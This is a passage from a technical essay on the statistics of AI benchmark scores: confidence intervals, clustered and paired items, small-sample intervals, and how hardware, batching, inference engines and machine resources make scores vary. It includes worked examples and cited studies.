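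By the same formula, two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose model A scores 72% and model B 68% on the same 200 items, with ten trials per item, and for both models B is about 0.11 and W about 0.10. The standard error of each benchmark accuracy is √(0.10/2,000), or 0.7 points. The four-point difference then has a standard error of 1.0 and a 95% interval from 2 to 6 points, so model A is better on these items. For generalized accuracy, each score has a standard error of √(0.12/200), or 2.4 points, and the interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to +10.8. This interval includes zero, so model B might well score higher on another 200 items.

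To compute the generalized standard error from real results, the evaluator averages the trials for each item, then divides the standard deviation of the n averages by √n. A common mistake is to treat all nK answers as independent. In Miller's case, with ten trials on each of 200 items, this gives a standard error of 1.1 points instead of the correct 2.2. The model also has to generate a new answer for each of the K trials, because a stored answer that the software returns ten times provides no more information than one answer.

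With only one trial per item, the evaluator can't separate B from W, because for right-or-wrong items they always add to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. The basic formula √(p(1 − p)/n) uses that sum, so it is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, unless the model is equally likely to succeed on every item. An evaluator who wants the narrower interval needs at least two trials on each item.

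Some evaluators try to remove the within-item variance, W, by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. Miller advises against this. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, x, the model's probability of answering an item correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero turns every probability above one half into a certain success and every other into a certain failure. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays at 1/4. Temperature zero can also change the score. If x is spread evenly between one third and 1, the model's accuracy is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero.

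The population of items behind a confidence interval is partly hypothetical, because benchmark builders rarely draw items at random from an existing population. They write or collect items and discard some, so generalized accuracy refers to accuracy on the items the same process would produce if repeated. A narrow interval on olympiad problems can't be used to infer how well a model would perform on an engineer's spreadsheet.

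### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, translate one problem into several languages, or take many tasks from one software project. In extreme cases, a program generates dozens of items from one template. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

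Suppose the items come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group, known as the intraclass correlation. If each item has variance v, the sum of m independent results has variance mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the total is mv(1 + (m − 1)r). The factor by which the variance grows is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

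Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For example, 200 questions on 20 passages, with r = 0.2, have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and an effective sample size of about 71. At a score of 70%, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.4 points. If r were 1, the effective sample size would be 20.

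Miller's clustered standard error serves the same purpose without needing an estimate of r. It takes the ordinary variance and adds, for every two items in the same group, the product of their deviations from the average score. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

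| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. Meta's report on Llama 3 was one of the first to print confidence intervals for reading comprehension tests, and Miller concludes that those intervals were probably too narrow.

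The clustered formula becomes unreliable when there are few groups, because it estimates from them how much groups differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 software repositories. Qiu took the public results of 129 systems, drew many subsets of 40 tasks, and checked how often a 95% interval from the subset contained the system's score on all 500. This share, called the interval's coverage, should be 95%.

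The ordinary interval reached 95% coverage when the 40 tasks were chosen at random, but only 83% when they all came from one repository. The usual correction, which resamples whole repositories from the data, did much worse. Its coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, because resampling a single repository returns the same repository every time.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate r from other systems' results on the same benchmark. Ten systems gave an r of about 0.037, and widening the intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect brought coverage back to 94% or 95%. Results from three earlier systems predicted the spread of scores nearly as well as results from ten. The estimate suits a typical system but can be wrong for a particular one, because r ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems.

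Even a small r matters when groups are large. Scores from 20 tasks in each of two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for 40 random tasks, so those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Scores from five tasks in each of eight repositories were slightly more precise than scores from 40 random tasks. The full benchmark has about 42 tasks per repository on average, so the median r of 0.034 gives a design effect of about 2.4. For a claim about Python projects in general, the 500 tasks therefore give at most as much precision as about 210 independent ones, and less after allowing for the repositories' unequal sizes. The grouping doesn't matter if the claim is only about these 500 tasks.

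### Two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item and analyse the differences. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and subtraction removes most of that shared bad luck. With d for the difference on one item,

standard error of the difference = (standard deviation of d) / √n

The evaluator can also calculate the standard error of the difference between two models' scores from each model's standard error and the correlation ρ between their item scores, as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B). With ρ = 0, this is the formula for models tested on separate sets of items.

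Suppose that on 500 items model A gets 375 right (75%) and model B gets 350 (70%). The formula for separate sets of items gives the five-point difference a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from −0.5 to +10.5. The item-level results show that both models got 315 items right, only A got 60, only B got 35, and neither got 90. The difference d is 1 on 60 items, −1 on 35 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 95/500 − 0.05² = 0.1875. The standard error falls to √(0.1875/500), or 1.9 points, and the interval now runs from 1.2 to 8.8, which excludes zero and is evidence that A is better.

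Pairing also reduces the number of items an evaluator needs. With the variance in this example, an evaluator needs about 590 shared items for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap, compared with about 1,250 per model with separate sets. The gain depends on the same items being hard for both models, which is usually the case. Pairing isn't enough to show that the four-point lead in the 200-item example is real. If the correlation between the two models' success probabilities is 0.5, the interval for the lead in generalized accuracy narrows only to between −1 and +9 points.

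Miller's paper uses an invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how the corrections combine. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher on the coding test HumanEval and 2.7 points higher on MGSM, while Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on the mathematics test MATH. After the corrections, only Galleon's lead on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the paired interval for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's runs from −7.2 to +1.0, which includes zero. On MGSM, Dreadnought's lead would be significant with ordinary standard errors but is not with clustered ones.

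Miller also gives a formula for planning. To detect a difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level,

n = 7.85 × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ²

where ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. Finding a three-point difference takes 969 items if ω² is 1/9 and the answers have no within-item noise, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. On a test of 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, raising the number of trials from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5 when W is 1/6 for each model. Unlimited trials would lower it only to 6.6.

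A paired comparison requires the results for each item. If a developer publishes only two percentages, readers have to use the wider interval. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

### Small tests and extreme scores

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that many benchmarks now have few results because expert-written items are expensive. Their examples include MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and FrontierMath, with about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems.

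On simulated benchmarks with 100 items and a known true accuracy, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers thousands of times, also did badly, because resampling 20 answers adds no new information.

The normal interval's coverage averages 92.5%, but it is much lower for extreme scores than for middling ones. By exact calculation for 100 items, the interval covers a true accuracy of 50% about 94% of the time, which is close enough for most purposes. It covers a true accuracy of 98% only about 87% of the time, mainly because perfect scores produce zero-width intervals.

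The Wilson interval avoids this. The normal interval asks which values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from that score. Wilson's method computes the standard error from each candidate value and keeps the candidates that the observed score would not contradict. With z = 1.96 and observed score p, this gives

(p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )) / (1 + z²/n)

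Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The calculation starts with every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely and updates on the results. After s right answers out of n, the accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the starting assumption, the evaluator can say there is a 95% probability that the accuracy lies inside the interval, which a confidence interval does not allow.

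| Result on 20 items | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 right | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 right | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The two alternatives give nearly the same interval, and either takes one line of code. For grouped items in small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that only the interval from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage, while the ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not. Such a model takes more work and depends on its starting assumptions, but with a flat prior it usually did no worse than the normal interval even when those assumptions were wrong.

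This criticism doesn't affect most of Miller's paper. Miller applied the theorem to tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. They don't give a minimum number because it depends on the score and on the structure of the items. The Wilson interval takes no extra work and gives nearly the same result on large tests, so an evaluator with independent right-or-wrong items has no reason to use anything else. On a benchmark of a few hundred items with a score near 60%, though, ignoring the grouping or the pairing will usually cause far more error than choosing the normal interval.

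### What a mixed model adds

The methods so far treat items as interchangeable. A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, estimates something about each one. In a simple version, every AI model has an ability a, every item has a difficulty d, and the two determine the chance x of a right answer:

ln( x / (1 − x) ) = a − d

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The analysis is called "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed unknowns and difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width it estimates. Averaging the model's chance of a correct answer over that curve gives its generalized accuracy. If the difficulties centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the model with ability 1 has a generalized accuracy of about 68%.

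Keller and colleagues fitted generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the answers of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages. The GLMM intervals were the narrowest, followed by those from averaging repeated trials and then those from the basic formula.

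The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The simple version requires that item difficulties follow a bell curve and that an item that is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them. If one company's models are particularly weak in chemistry, the second assumption fails unless the evaluator adds a term for that weakness. NIST reports the gain for statistical models that are "well specified" and notes that a GLMM gives the evaluator some ways to check this. Someone testing one AI model on one benchmark has little data for such checks, so the average over trials is safer.

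When many models are evaluated, the estimates of question difficulty may be more useful than the narrower intervals. NIST found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels are poor. A question with an estimated difficulty far above the rest is also worth checking for a wrong answer key.

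A GLMM also separates B from W, which indicates whether an evaluator should add questions or trials. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across repeats of the same question, but their success varied more from question to question. Extra trials would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task, while new questions are more important for the table task.

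### Ten runs of the same agent

W can be large when a model takes many steps before anyone grades the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each model with two pieces of agent software and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

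Most published scores on such benchmarks come from a single run. Within a combination, the highest and lowest of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This range grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the variation. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by two points or more about a third of the time, and developers often advertise gains of that size.

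With the temperature set to zero, the standard deviation across runs stayed the same or rose, and it reached 1.8 points for Qwen3-32B with the agent software R2E-Gym. In one pair of these runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. In the first run, the model put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it searched more widely and succeeded. The small differences that start such divergence come from the inference engine and the test environment.

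Miller's warning about temperature applies here as well. With the simpler agent software, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned for coding, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero to reduce noise would have measured a much weaker agent without reducing the noise.

With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. Because repeated runs use the same 500 tasks, this standard deviation is the standard error of benchmark accuracy for one run, √(W/500), where W is the within-item variance. W is therefore about 0.11, or about half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23. Other figures from the study also suggest that the agent is inconsistent. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

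Ten runs reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 1.5 points to 0.5, but they reduce the standard error of generalized accuracy only from 2.1 to 1.6. The generalized figures do not yet account for tasks that come from the same repositories. Both standard errors apply to only one configuration.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. This counts only the variation between runs, so it applies to benchmark accuracy. If two agents each have a B of 0.11 and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, a generalized difference below about four points can't be detected reliably, even with unlimited runs on 500 tasks. For two versions of one agent with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is a little under two points. A developer who reports a two-point gain after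 nine runs may have shown that the new version is better on SWE-bench Verified without showing that it is better at fixing software.

### A small benchmark: TASTE

The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) needs almost all of these corrections. It tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each of its 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred, so guessing would score 50% on average. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%.

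The basic formula gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 points, and a 95% interval from 50% to 70%. Wilson's method gives an interval from 49.8% to 69.4%. Taken alone, the result is borderline evidence of any ability, and Baig and colleagues describe it as only narrowly above chance.

The 92 pairs are not independent, because they draw on 50 proposals and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. If a model misjudges a proposal that appears in many pairs, it may get several of them wrong at once. The average pair shares a proposal with at least five others. Nobody has published the correlation between such pairs. If it were 0.1, the design effect would be about 1.5, the effective sample size about 60, and the interval roughly 48% to 72%.

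Fable 5 is also in the headline because it had the highest score. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, each score would have had a standard error of 5.2 points. The highest score would have averaged about 59.6%, which is 1.84 standard errors above 50%, and the lowest would have averaged 40.4%. The actual scores ran from about 41% to 60%. The comparison is rough, because models with similar tendencies make similar mistakes and because Baig and colleagues averaged each model's score over two prompts and both orders of the proposals. Still, the spread in the chart is about what guessing would produce, so the chart is not a good basis for ranking the models.

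Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a second format where it graded one proposal at a time. If the first two scores came from separate samples, their 12-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points. But they come from the same pairs, so the paired formula applies. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 10 points and the interval would exclude zero. Baig and colleagues have the item-level results needed to calculate the actual margin.

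Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, with an interval of roughly 58% to 80%. Together with its overall score of 60%, this implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, even though the researchers had instructed them not to. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of several ways of splitting the results to look for causes of failure, and 18 pairs is a very small sample. It could be tested on a new set of pairs.

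Baig and colleagues also report researchers' accuracy, which was 77% on 85 of the pairs, with an interval of about 68% to 86%. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%. The 17-point gap between researchers and Fable 5 has an interval of about 4 to 30 points if the pairs are independent, but the lower end falls almost to zero with the design effect of 1.5. Choosing the best model for this comparison doesn't weaken the finding, because selection tends to inflate the model's score and make the gap look smaller. The evidence that researchers outperform the models is therefore stronger than the evidence that any of the models does better than chance.

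## Variation from hardware and serving software

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero to remove deliberate randomness. The differences start with the way computers add numbers. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested at temperature zero still varied between runs, and moving a model to another GPU or inference engine may change its answers to many items.

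### From rounding to a different answer

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, the result rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again.

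Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 to show that the order of addition can change a BF16 result. The first value above 1.0 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first leads to a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is slightly closer to that than to 1.0. Starting with 1.0 gives 1.0, because each sum rounds back down. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these three numbers.

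Producing one token takes a vast number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, divides this work among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that, in the operations a language model normally uses, the order of addition does not depend on which core finishes first, although this is a common explanation for varying outputs. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit.

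The order of addition usually changes because of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A large batch has enough sums for each core to do whole ones. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel cuts each long sum into pieces, adds the pieces on separate cores and then combines the subtotals. One user's result therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling, which the user can neither see nor control. The effect is erratic. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in batches of 8, 32 and 128, and only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58. The difference did not reappear when Verma repeated the comparison five times.

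The type of GPU can also affect results, because engines use different kernels on different chips. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that for the same multiplication, a common rule would divide the sums into 2 pieces on NVIDIA's A100, 8 on its L40S and 16 on its H100. The chips' specialized matrix circuits also round differently between generations, in ways NVIDIA has not documented.

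These differences are tiny and usually have no effect on the text, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same prompt, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the model wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

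Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took the gap between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities, so a gap of 0.1 means that the top token is about 10% more probable than the runner-up. A token can flip only if the change of hardware moves the gap by more than its own size. In three small open models, about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, and switching to another type of GPU in BF16 moved the gap by a median of 0.063. They estimate the chance p that any one token flips, and then the chance that a text of L tokens differs somewhere:

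p = ½ × P(gap < shift)

chance of a different text = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

The formula includes the factor of one half because a shift in the other direction only widens the lead. With a shift of 0.063, roughly 0.6% of gaps are small enough to close, so p is about 0.3%. A 100-token answer would then differ about 26% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 95% of the time. Reasoning models are the most exposed because they write long answers. The formula is approximate, with a median prediction 1.5 times the measured rate.

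After the first flip, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server grouped them into batches, and compared the 512-token answers. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs diverged immediately.

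The other prompts in a batch can also change answers sampled at a temperature above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) varied these prompts and tracked token probabilities in four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, and the pattern was similar for every model and chip. Fixing the random seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a sampled answer, because the same random draw can select a different token when the probabilities have changed.

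### How far the scores move

Changes in hardware or batching often change the text a model generates, but they don't necessarily change its score. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of items. On a single GPU, differences in the batches alone changed up to 25% of texts.

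Verma changed only the attention backend, the part of the serving software that computes how each token draws on earlier ones. With a 512-token limit, switching from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed Qwen3-8B's output text on 55% of 256 GSM8K items. With a shorter limit, the text changed on 52% of items for Qwen3-8B, 43% for Mistral-7B and 39% for Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated runs with the same backend differed on only 0.86% of items, so the switch caused nearly all of the change.

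Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six items. A difference that size would not be unusual if, say, 13 answers had improved and 7 had got worse. Verma did not repeat the accuracy comparison, so the result doesn't show that either backend is better.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores more directly. They ran four models at temperature zero under all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

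| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure is a standard deviation, though the paper's abstract calls it "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which could be read as the gap between the best and worst results. For 12 scores on 30 problems to have a standard deviation that large, the highest and lowest must be at least 20 percentage points apart.

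Most of that spread comes from the small size of the test. If changing the configuration only gave the model a fresh attempt at every problem, the standard deviation would be √(W/n), the formula for benchmark accuracy with one trial per item, where W is the within-item variance and n is the number of items. With 30 problems and W between 0.1 and 0.25, that is 6 to 9 points. With 500 problems and W at 0.1, it is 1.4 points. Both estimates are close to the measurements. Rounding differences therefore act much like extra randomness in the answers, and they largely average out over a few hundred items.

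Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7. With 16 attempts per AIME problem, the first model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 attempts, the standard deviations were 0.4 and 0.7. They attribute most of the BF16 variation to limited precision, but if W is 0.1, random sampling alone would produce standard deviations of 1.4 points with 16 attempts and 0.7 with 64. These results are not good evidence that BF16 makes averaged scores less reliable.

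The choice of inference engine can have a much larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five popular engines with a reference, the Hugging Face transformers library. All runs used one H100 GPU, one request at a time, temperature zero and 16-bit precision (FP16). These are the GSM8K scores for two of the models.

| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 4B |
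|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 90.83% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 90.47% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 90.45% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 90.45% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 90.45% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 90.75% |

The DeepSeek model's scores span 16.6 points, but two engines account for nearly all of that spread. The other four scores are within 0.23 points of each other. Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to default settings. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This hurts performance in arithmetic, where the same numbers recur. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. Ollama also added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. LMDeploy added the same token, and removing it raised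 the score by 4.70 points, exactly matching SGLang and llama.cpp.

Anyone who knows about these defaults can correct them. The remaining numerical differences are harder to remove, but their effect on scores depends on the size of the test, as in the AIME results. The extra token did not affect Qwen3 4B, whose scores spanned only 0.4 points on the 1,319 items of GSM8K but 4.1 points, or about eight items, on the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond. LMDeploy picked arbitrarily between tokens with identical scores, and making it pick the first one, as the reference does, lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3.54 points, or seven items.

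The engine seldom changed the order of the models, because most of their scores were far apart. The ranking matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. In the other, a model that led another by 2.5 points on GPQA-Diamond with the reference trailed it by half a point with LMDeploy.

### When the machine is part of the task

A coding agent installs software, runs programs and reads the results, so the computer it works on affects what it can do. This computer is separate from the GPUs that run the model. Even a model that produced identical text every time could pass the same task on one computer and fail it on another.

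Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic first treated this amount as both a guaranteed minimum and a strict limit, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a task. As many as 6% of tasks failed for infrastructure reasons, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard, which uses a more lenient system.

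Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with a limit of three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate showed no clear change between strict enforcement and the threefold limit (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold limit and no limit, success rose by almost 4 percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The total gain in success from strict enforcement to no limit was 6 points (p < 0.01).

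The second rise was larger than the fall in errors because extra memory made new solutions possible. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory but crashes under a tight limit before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. A tight limit therefore favours models that use less memory, and the resource setting could change which of two models scores higher.

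Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource amounts for each task, a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. It suggests choosing them so that scores at the two levels "fall within noise of each other", and considers three times the recommended resources a suitable limit for Terminal-Bench. Specifying two amounts is a good idea, but the test for choosing them is weak because even quite different scores could pass it in a small or noisy experiment. In Anthropic's data, scores up to the threefold limit varied by just under two points. If the p-value of 0.40 compares the two ends of that range, the standard error was about 2.3 points, and a true gain of five points would also fit the data. It would be better to set a margin in advance, as in a non-inferiority test, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores to lie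 within it.

On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory levels. Scores rose at every step, but five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no interval for this gain. If W is about 0.1, as it was for one of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the margin of error is about 1.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Anthropic also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly under heavy traffic, but did not measure the effect. It advises doubting any leaderboard gap below three points unless the two configurations are documented and matched.

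Hardware matters even more when the benchmark measures speed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited three benchmarks in which an agent must make existing software run faster. Each task has a reference patch, a known improvement that the agent's work must match or approach. The researchers replayed the reference patches for all 740 tasks three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and checked whether each patch still met the benchmark's own standard for a valid improvement.

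| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch faster in all 12 replays | Valid by the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf did worst because most of its reference patches barely change the running time, so a small fluctuation can make an improvement look like a slowdown. Its measurements were the least noisy of the three benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across replays for the typical task's running time. GSO's patches have large effects, but its rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, so one weak test can disqualify a task.

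Requiring success in all 12 replays is also strict, since a task that met its rule 95% of the time would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues replayed reference patches, not the agents' patches, so the audit shows that many tasks have an unstable target but doesn't measure how far an agent's score would move on another machine.

A single task could greatly change an agent's overall score on SWE-fficiency. The benchmark divides each patch's speed-up by the reference patch's speed-up, sets a minimum of 0.001 for this ratio, and combines the ratios using a harmonic mean, which gives very low values a great deal of weight. An agent that exactly matched the reference on all 498 tasks would score 1.0. If one task then fell to the minimum, the score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000) ≈ 0.33. In one real submission, a single task near the minimum accounted for a third of the total weight.

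### What more items can and cannot fix

Switching to another configuration makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If 5% of items change in each direction on average, the expected change in score is zero, but the two groups will differ in size by chance on a particular test. The difference in score has a standard deviation of √(0.10/n), which is 2.2 points on 198 items, 0.9 on 1,319 and 0.3 on 10,000. Rounding mostly produces this kind of error, which shrinks as items are added.

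A repetition penalty systematically lowers the score, as the short output limit did in Verma's GSM8K test, so adding items narrows the error bar but doesn't correct the score. The evaluator can measure the loss only by also running the test without the penalty. A strict memory limit or a slow machine can also systematically lower an agent's score, because it affects many tasks in the same direction.

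Repeating the run doesn't reveal the shift either. Pape and colleagues ran every combination with 12 random seeds, and on GSM8K most engines gave the same score all 12 times. Ollama's score of 61.87% for the DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of zero, which could easily be mistaken for high precision. The sample size for this kind of error is the number of configurations, which is one here.

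Comparing two models on the same items removes the shift only if the shift affects both equally. With the reference software, Qwen3 4B led Llama 3.1 8B by 6.6 points on GSM8K. With Ollama, it led by 16.5 points, because Ollama's defaults lowered Llama's score by about 10 points and barely lowered Qwen's. Both leads are correct for their configurations, but only the first compares the models fairly.

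### Fixing, sampling or making the engine deterministic

The easiest remedy is to keep the configuration fixed and publish it. Pape and colleagues ask evaluators to report the exact model file and the sampling settings, which Vaccaro's template already covers, as well as the engine and its version, the hardware, how the software builds the prompt, and which optimizations are on. Researchers often leave out these details. Pape and colleagues used a language model to classify conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and identified 9,018 whose authors had run models themselves. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the engine.

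The record has to include the prompt exactly as the model received it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changed when their runs continued past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6% of outputs appeared to depend on the GPU when the change of date was the real cause. They held the date constant for their published results.

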